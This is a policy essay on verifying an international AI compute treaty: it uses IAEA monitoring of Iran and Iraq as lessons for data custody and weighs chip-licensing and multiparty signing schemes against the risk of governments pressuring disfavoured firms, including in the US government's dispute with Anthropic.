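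Iran could also weaken the monitoring by refusing access to the agency's equipment, which needed servicing every three months. In September 2021, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that Iran's refusal was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to keep track of the program. Iran and the agency reached a new arrangement that month, but Iran then kept inspectors out of a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts (Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*).

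An attack on the Karaj workshop that June had destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and that camera's recordings were missing. Grossi found it "very strange" that they had disappeared (Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*). An unnamed Iranian official replied that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device too (Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*). Because the only copy was kept on the site, the agency couldn't determine whether the attack had destroyed the recordings or Iran had concealed them.

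In June 2022, Iran ordered the removal of all 27 cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors took the first ones down and left them at the sites, with their data, under IAEA seals (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2022). About 40 cameras required by Iran's basic inspection agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

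Grossi said the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back within three to four weeks. It wasn't, and by 2025 the agency had concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made (IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). Even if a seal protects old recordings indefinitely, they lose much of their value when a long enough gap in monitoring follows them.

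None of these accounts alleges that Iran watched the footage. It had little reason to, since the cameras showed its own workshops. A host that held sealed records of chatbot users would have a much stronger motive to get past the encryption.

Direct transmission would have reduced Iran's leverage, because even if Iran had switched the cameras off, the IAEA would have kept the data they had already sent. By one count, the IAEA had 1,250 cameras in 33 countries, and more than 400 of them sent data to Vienna (IranWire).

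### Iran since the 2025 attacks

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on July 2. One lawmaker said inspectors would need approval from the Supreme National Security Council, and another said Iran would stop allowing the agency's cameras (Courthouse News). The agency replied that nothing could suspend its basic agreement with Iran.

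Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025. On November 20, the IAEA's board demanded more reporting on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026, Iran wrote that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28.

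The agency now relies heavily on satellite images. In early 2026, they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what was inside. Images of a data center would have the same weakness, showing construction and cooling equipment but little about the computing done there.

In September 2026, 23 members of the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, while Russia, China and Niger voted against (CNN, *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked*, 2026). Russia and China can veto any action by the council. In the quarter to mid-November, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections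 resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

An AI treaty would probably face the same problem in a serious crisis. Custody rules can expose a refusal and give other members grounds to respond, but a government that expects an attack may decide that hiding its equipment is worth the penalty.

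### Iraq and the fear of spies

In November 2026, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization accused the IAEA's Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)). The article gives no evidence for this. Iran also wrote to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency's work had to stay confidential (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

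A narrower complaint is easier to support. Iran's foreign ministry says that US and European pressure has led to repeated early leaks of IAEA reports to Western media (Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026)). The Associated Press story about Iran's letter was based on a confidential report that the IAEA had sent to member states that day. This shows that confidentiality gets weaker when a treaty body has to send its findings to many governments. Any member state could have shared the report, so the story doesn't establish that the IAEA leaked it or that anyone put pressure on the IAEA.

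The American eavesdropping in Iraq in the 1990s is much stronger evidence for the host states' position. UN inspectors had set up remote cameras at Iraqi sites, with relay stations that sent the pictures to Baghdad. Barton Gellman of *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in this system without telling the UN commission that ran it. Governments supplied much of the commission's staff and equipment, which made infiltration easier. The commission's successor hired inspectors as UN employees.

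An AI treaty body should therefore buy and test its own equipment, and avoid borrowing staff from intelligence agencies. Direct transmission needs these precautions most, because a link that sends data abroad every second is more useful to a spy than a disk that inspectors read four times a year.

### Security, citizens and unequal control

Iraq and Iran both had things to hide from inspectors, but governments with no violations to hide could raise some of the same objections to international custody. A large data center may run military planning or intelligence software alongside commercial chatbots, and even a list of its busiest hours might help an enemy decide when to attack it. The treaty could exclude military computers, but a government that wanted to cheat could then use them to train a forbidden model. A reasonable compromise would be to keep detailed readings from sensitive buildings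 under seal on site and send out only totals.

A host state might also object on behalf of its citizens. If a treaty body abroad lost a German user's stored prompts, she could complain to a German regulator about her chatbot company, but the treaty body's immunity would probably block a lawsuit against it. The same immunity keeps repressive governments from obtaining the files. The treaty could give users an independent tribunal with power to order deletion and compensation. A democracy could fairly refuse to hand over personal records until such a tribunal existed.

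The complaint about unequal control also has some merit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects their civilian sites only under voluntary agreements. Governments that fund inspections voluntarily can also gain influence, because they can stop paying. The agency put the annual cost of verifying Iran's commitments under the 2015 deal and a related inspection agreement at €10.4 million in 2025, including €4.6 million from contributions outside its regular budget. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would have the most chips and probably the most say over the rules, while a smaller country might open its data centers to inspectors it had no part in choosing.

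A host could less easily claim that international custody served its rivals if every member stored the same records in the same way and inspectors visited sites in Virginia as often as those in Malaysia. Repressive governments would still make the claim, but negotiators could judge it by what the host asked for. A host worried about foreign spies should be satisfied with inspecting the equipment and blocking suspicious transmissions, because a readable copy of every user's records would not help it stop them.

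A treaty body may also be slow to defend users. A former IAEA official and a former US diplomat told CNN that the agency sometimes played down problems with Iran, partly to avoid confrontation. Inspectors who found police searching a customer registry might keep quiet for the same reason, since the host controls their visas and access. A duty to publish any known breach of the custody rules would make it harder for them to stay silent.

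### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that a government keeps in another country, where they have legal protection like that of an embassy. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, wanted its government to be able to work even if it lost control of its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of its most important databases, such as the population and land registers, in a data center owned by the government of Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian area without permission, and the agreement protects the data from search and seizure.

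A host state could use a data embassy to satisfy a law against sending data abroad, because the records would legally remain under its control. If China kept its monitoring records in a Chinese data embassy in Switzerland, inspectors could access them there, and Chinese officials couldn't block access by closing a building in Shanghai. But the Chinese government would own the servers and could read everything on them, so Chinese users would be no safer from surveillance than before.

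Monitoring data would be safer if the treaty body had both the legal protection and the encryption keys. The body could keep the data in a protected room in the host country, which would ease fears about exporting it, or in an archive in a neutral country. The protected room would depend on the host keeping its promise to respect the legal protection. Luxembourg, which stores a backup of Estonia's land register, has little reason to want that data, but a repressive host might badly want a list of its critics' accounts. The neutral archive would be safer for users, but the host would have to let the data leave the country.

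A workable compromise might be to keep encrypted records in the host country and the keys in the neutral one. The host could be sure that no bulk data had left, and officials who broke into the room would find only unreadable files. For each approved check, the treaty body would send a key to the protected equipment, which would erase the key afterwards. The host could still refuse entry or destroy the disks. A second encrypted copy abroad would solve that problem, if the host would accept it.

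### What a host can record for itself

International custody and encryption protect the treaty body's copy of the data, but they do not stop a host state from measuring the same things itself or using its laws to obtain the operator's own records. If a treaty sensor clamps around a chip's power cable, officials can put a second clamp beside it. They can also use an optical splitter to copy the light in a fiber before it reaches the treaty's network tap.

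How much custody adds therefore depends on whether the host could get the same information elsewhere.

| Record | The host's other sources | What international custody adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Sellers, customs records and operators | Very little |
| Power readings | Its own meters | Very little |
| Customer names | Each cloud provider | No single national file to search |
| Stored prompts | The operator, if it keeps originals | A lot if the operator deletes them; otherwise little |
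| Links between one customer's accounts at several providers | Only by collecting and matching every provider's files | A lot |
| Notes of staff interviews | Hidden microphones or pressure on employees | A lot |

The case for direct transmission is strongest for interview notes, because companies have no business reason to hold a copy and the notes could endanger the people interviewed. Inspectors could type the notes on the treaty body's own computer and send them out of the country before leaving the room. For stored prompts, a strict rule requiring the operator to delete them would protect users better than a secure archive in Vienna.

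A treaty could also forbid hosts from attaching their own devices to monitored equipment or demanding copies of treaty records. Inspectors already have to look for hidden cables that might carry secret work, so they could look for extra taps during the same visits. They would probably find a crude device in a server room, but they would be much less likely to find one at the local telephone company, where the host could legally record the same traffic out of their sight.

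## Chip licences as a means of pressure on disfavored firms

Encryption and secure archives can keep a host government from reading monitoring data, but they wouldn't protect a firm whose chips the government could turn off. Under offline licensing, a chip would slow or stop without a fresh licence, so anyone able to withhold the licence would have that power. An official could use it without surveillance, as long as she knew which chips belonged to the firm.

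The threat of losing a licence might be enough to pressure a firm. A data center operator that had to renew its licences every week might drop a dissident newspaper as a customer without anyone telling it to. Officials could also use renewals to get data they couldn't otherwise see, by hinting that a delayed licence would arrive once the operator shared a customer's file.

A host government can already cut a firm's electricity or seize its servers. Withholding a licence would attract less attention, because police don't have to enter a building and the official responsible can blame a technical fault.

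### How a chip gets permission

The chip generates a large random number it has never used before. Its owner sends the number to an authority, which signs it with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. The chip checks the signature against a public key it already holds, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops if the allowance reaches zero. An old licence won't work again because it matches an old number. Scher and Thiergart note that the owner can carry the licence to the chip on a physical drive, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

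Ansari describes a 2024 design from the research institute RAND that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, a 30-day job would take more than eight years. The idea resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks some features of a processor until the customer has a licence.

The quickest version would need no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes adding licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The authority can issue numbered licences for each chip in advance. The sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 would use up in about six days. Petrie estimates that engineers could build a first version in three months and deploy a finished one within a year, though someone with expensive equipment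 might be able to break it. Governments could require the update by law, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty, so firms might need permission to run chips they already own.

A stronger version would build the lock into new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes thousands of small "security blocks" spread across each chip, each checking licences independently and controlling some essential function. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. This is still only a design. A stronger lock would also leave a firm with fewer options if it were unfairly refused a licence, because its chips would be as hard for it to unlock as for a smuggler.

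### Chips that refuse certain work

A compliance-locked chip would not run anything that broke the treaty's rules. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to build one. Chips could sign records of what they had run and receive new licences only if the records showed no violations, or each chip could automatically check its own work for compliance.

An automatic check would leave officials no discretion over individual firms, but it would give whoever wrote the rules power over everyone. Petrie suggests that future licences could limit a chip to particular models or approved tasks. A host could then block an uncensored model on every licensed chip in the country without finding out who was using it.

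*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would set such rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. Licences can also carry other conditions. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to prove their location before they will work.

### Who holds the signing key

Petrie (2024) argues that chip manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve too many to avoid bad publicity. But in the firmware version, a manufacturer could still change who issues licences, because the chip stores the authority's public key in its firmware and accepts any new firmware the manufacturer has signed. A government that could give the manufacturer orders could therefore replace the authority's key with its own. The 2025 design prevents this by fixing the public key in the circuit.

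If the host's national authority held the key, it could refuse to sign licences for a firm it disliked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists grounds on which an authority might approve or deny a renewal, including a chip user's "legal status." A repressive host could open a criminal case against a firm and then deny it licences because of the case.

If a treaty body alone controlled the key, the host would lose this power. But other members might then use the treaty body against the host's firms, and Ansari expects many states to find such concentrated power unacceptable. A government afraid of a foreign shutdown would have a good reason to demand the key, and holding it would give the government power over its own firms.

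Several parties could share the power instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement under which starting a leading training run could require cryptographic approval from more than one party. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from, say, two-thirds of the approved regulators, mainly so that a thief who stole one key couldn't issue licences. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs, and no settled answer to who should sign or what happens when a signer doesn't respond.

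### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five parties hold keys: the host state, two other governments, the treaty body and a neutral organization. A chip accepts a licence only if three of them sign it. The parties could sign separately or each hold a piece of one signing key, much as the holders of stored data could split a decryption key.

A licence needs three of five signatures, so it takes three refusals to block a firm. If only the host refuses, any three of the other four signatories can still grant the licence. If one ally also refuses, the remaining three must all sign. The host also can't secretly license a forbidden training run by itself, because it would need two more signatures.

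Changing the number of signatures makes one kind of abuse harder and the other easier.

| Signatures required, out of five | Parties needed to grant a licence | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures sounds the most careful, but it would let the host shut down any firm just by not replying.

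Even if a licence needs signatures from three of five key holders, the host government can interfere with delivery. The firm's request has to leave the country and the signed licence has to come back. If both pass through the national authority, an official can hold one firm's request while every other firm gets its licence on time. The key holders would not receive the request, and the host could say that the firm had never applied.

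Petrie's remedies for network failures would also help here. Licences could last for several days, and firms could use satellite links or physical drives when the normal connection failed. Petrie estimates that a request takes only about 10 kilobytes. If that covers one chip, 1,000 chips would need about 10 megabytes. But a host could ban satellite terminals or stop the courier at the airport. The treaty would therefore need to treat interference with a licence as a violation by the host and give firms the right to contact the key holders directly.

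### When silence means no

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This safeguard would protect firms well if turning off a chip required an order. For example, if a chip ran until it received a stop order signed by three of the five parties, a host that blocked a firm's messages would only keep the firm's chips running.

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, so nobody has to order or approve a shutdown. Requiring more signatures for renewal therefore makes it easier to deny computing to a legitimate firm, even though the rule looks like a check on power.

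Petrie had good reason to make chips stop by default, because a smuggler could keep a stop order from reaching a hidden, shielded chip. A treaty that used stop orders would protect honest firms better but might fail to stop hidden data centers, its most important targets.

A compromise would keep the expiring licences but make signing automatic. Each party's equipment would sign every valid request unless three of the five parties had voted to suspend the firm. One party could unplug its own equipment, but the other four could supply the three signatures required.

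### Letting the treaty body watch without a veto

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the Verifier can see licences but can't block them. A small set of the Prover's chips would sign the licences. The Verifier would know which chips these were and would monitor all communication with them, by tapping the network or controlling physical access, so it would find out if the Prover licensed a secret data center. Backup signing chips in secure locations would keep the system working if someone sabotaged the main ones.

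This arrangement solves the problem between states, because a foreign rival couldn't turn off the host's computing. But if the Prover is the host government, it would still decide which of its own firms got licences. The Verifier could see requests that reached the signing chips and went unanswered, but not requests that officials never forwarded.

Firms would be much better off if each large company were the Prover for its own chips. Each company would sign its own licences while the treaty body watched, and the host would have no signature to withhold. The host could still seize a company's signing chips, so backups would need to be somewhere the host couldn't reach. This arrangement would work only as monitoring, since a company that wanted to cheat could license itself. The treaty body would then have to persuade governments to act.

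### The US government and Anthropic

No government has used chip licences against a firm, because no such licensing system is in operation. But governments already pressure particular AI companies by other means, including in a dispute that was partly about surveillance.

Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

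President Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Taken literally, the ban could have affected Anthropic's access to computing, since its suppliers Amazon and Google are also defense contractors. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

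Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. In September, in a separate case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law didn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Both rulings were in effect after the September decision.

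Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute shows how far a democratic government may go when an AI company refuses its terms, though it is not simply a case of persecution, because a government may choose its own suppliers. It also suggests that courts could be too slow to protect a firm that depended on chip licences. Lin first blocked the government's measures on March 27, which was 24 days after Hegseth's formal decision. If its licences had lasted six days, a firm in Anthropic's position could have been without computing power for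 more than two weeks by then.

The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). A firm whose chips had stopped working could show much greater harm, but judges might still defer to the government on national security.

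### China's control over chip purchases

China's approval system for Nvidia's H200 already lets officials decide which firms get the chip. Beijing said it was worried about hidden foreign access through the earlier H20, and with the H200 it reportedly also wanted to support Chinese chipmakers.

The news reports describe an import policy and don't show Beijing punishing a particular firm. But an approval system for imports could easily become one for chip licences. Refusing to renew a licence could stop all the chips a firm already has, which refusing a purchase can't do.

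### Safeguards against selective denial

Automatic renewal would help most if the treaty also limited the reasons for suspending a firm. It could allow suspension only for a short, published list of reasons, such as undeclared chips or a training run above the limit. A pending criminal case or a quarrel with a minister would then not justify refusal. In the March ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin criticized the government for giving the company no notice or chance to respond and for not considering less intrusive measures. A treaty could require these three steps before any suspension.

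A firm should also be able to appeal to a tribunal outside the host country, and its chips should keep running until the tribunal decides. The treaty can't allow that in every case, because on the earlier assumptions a company with 43,000 H100s could complete two-thirds of a 10^26-operation training run during a 60-day appeal. One solution would be to slow the company's chips to 10 percent of their normal speed during the appeal, instead of 1 percent. They could then complete only about 7 percent of the run in 60 days, but the company might be able to keep its most important services going.

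Backup signers would stop a host from exploiting delays. If one party didn't answer within two days, for example, a named substitute could sign. Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted copies of the signing keys in several places, because destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips.

Longer licences would give firms more time to find another delivery route or go to court, but a power cut could remove that protection. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it shuts down, so a host that controlled the electricity supply could stop delivering a firm's licences and then cut its power for a minute. A firm could get around this with the firmware version, which lets a chip store several unused licences and start a new one after a restart. The main 2025 design doesn't allow this because each licence has to match a new random number, though a variant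 that numbers its requests in order might let the authority sign several licences in advance.

Small firms need the most protection and pose the least risk to the treaty. A newsroom that ran eight H100s all year would use about 70,000 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of what a 10^26-operation run requires. The treaty could give such owners licences that last for the life of the chip, if it could detect people combining many exempt chips into one large cluster.

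That exemption would matter less if small firms couldn't buy chips. *The Closing Window* recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and having them rent from large data centers, which governments can track more easily. The host government could then cut off a newsroom that had no chip licence of its own by threatening the data center's licences until the operator closed the newsroom's account.
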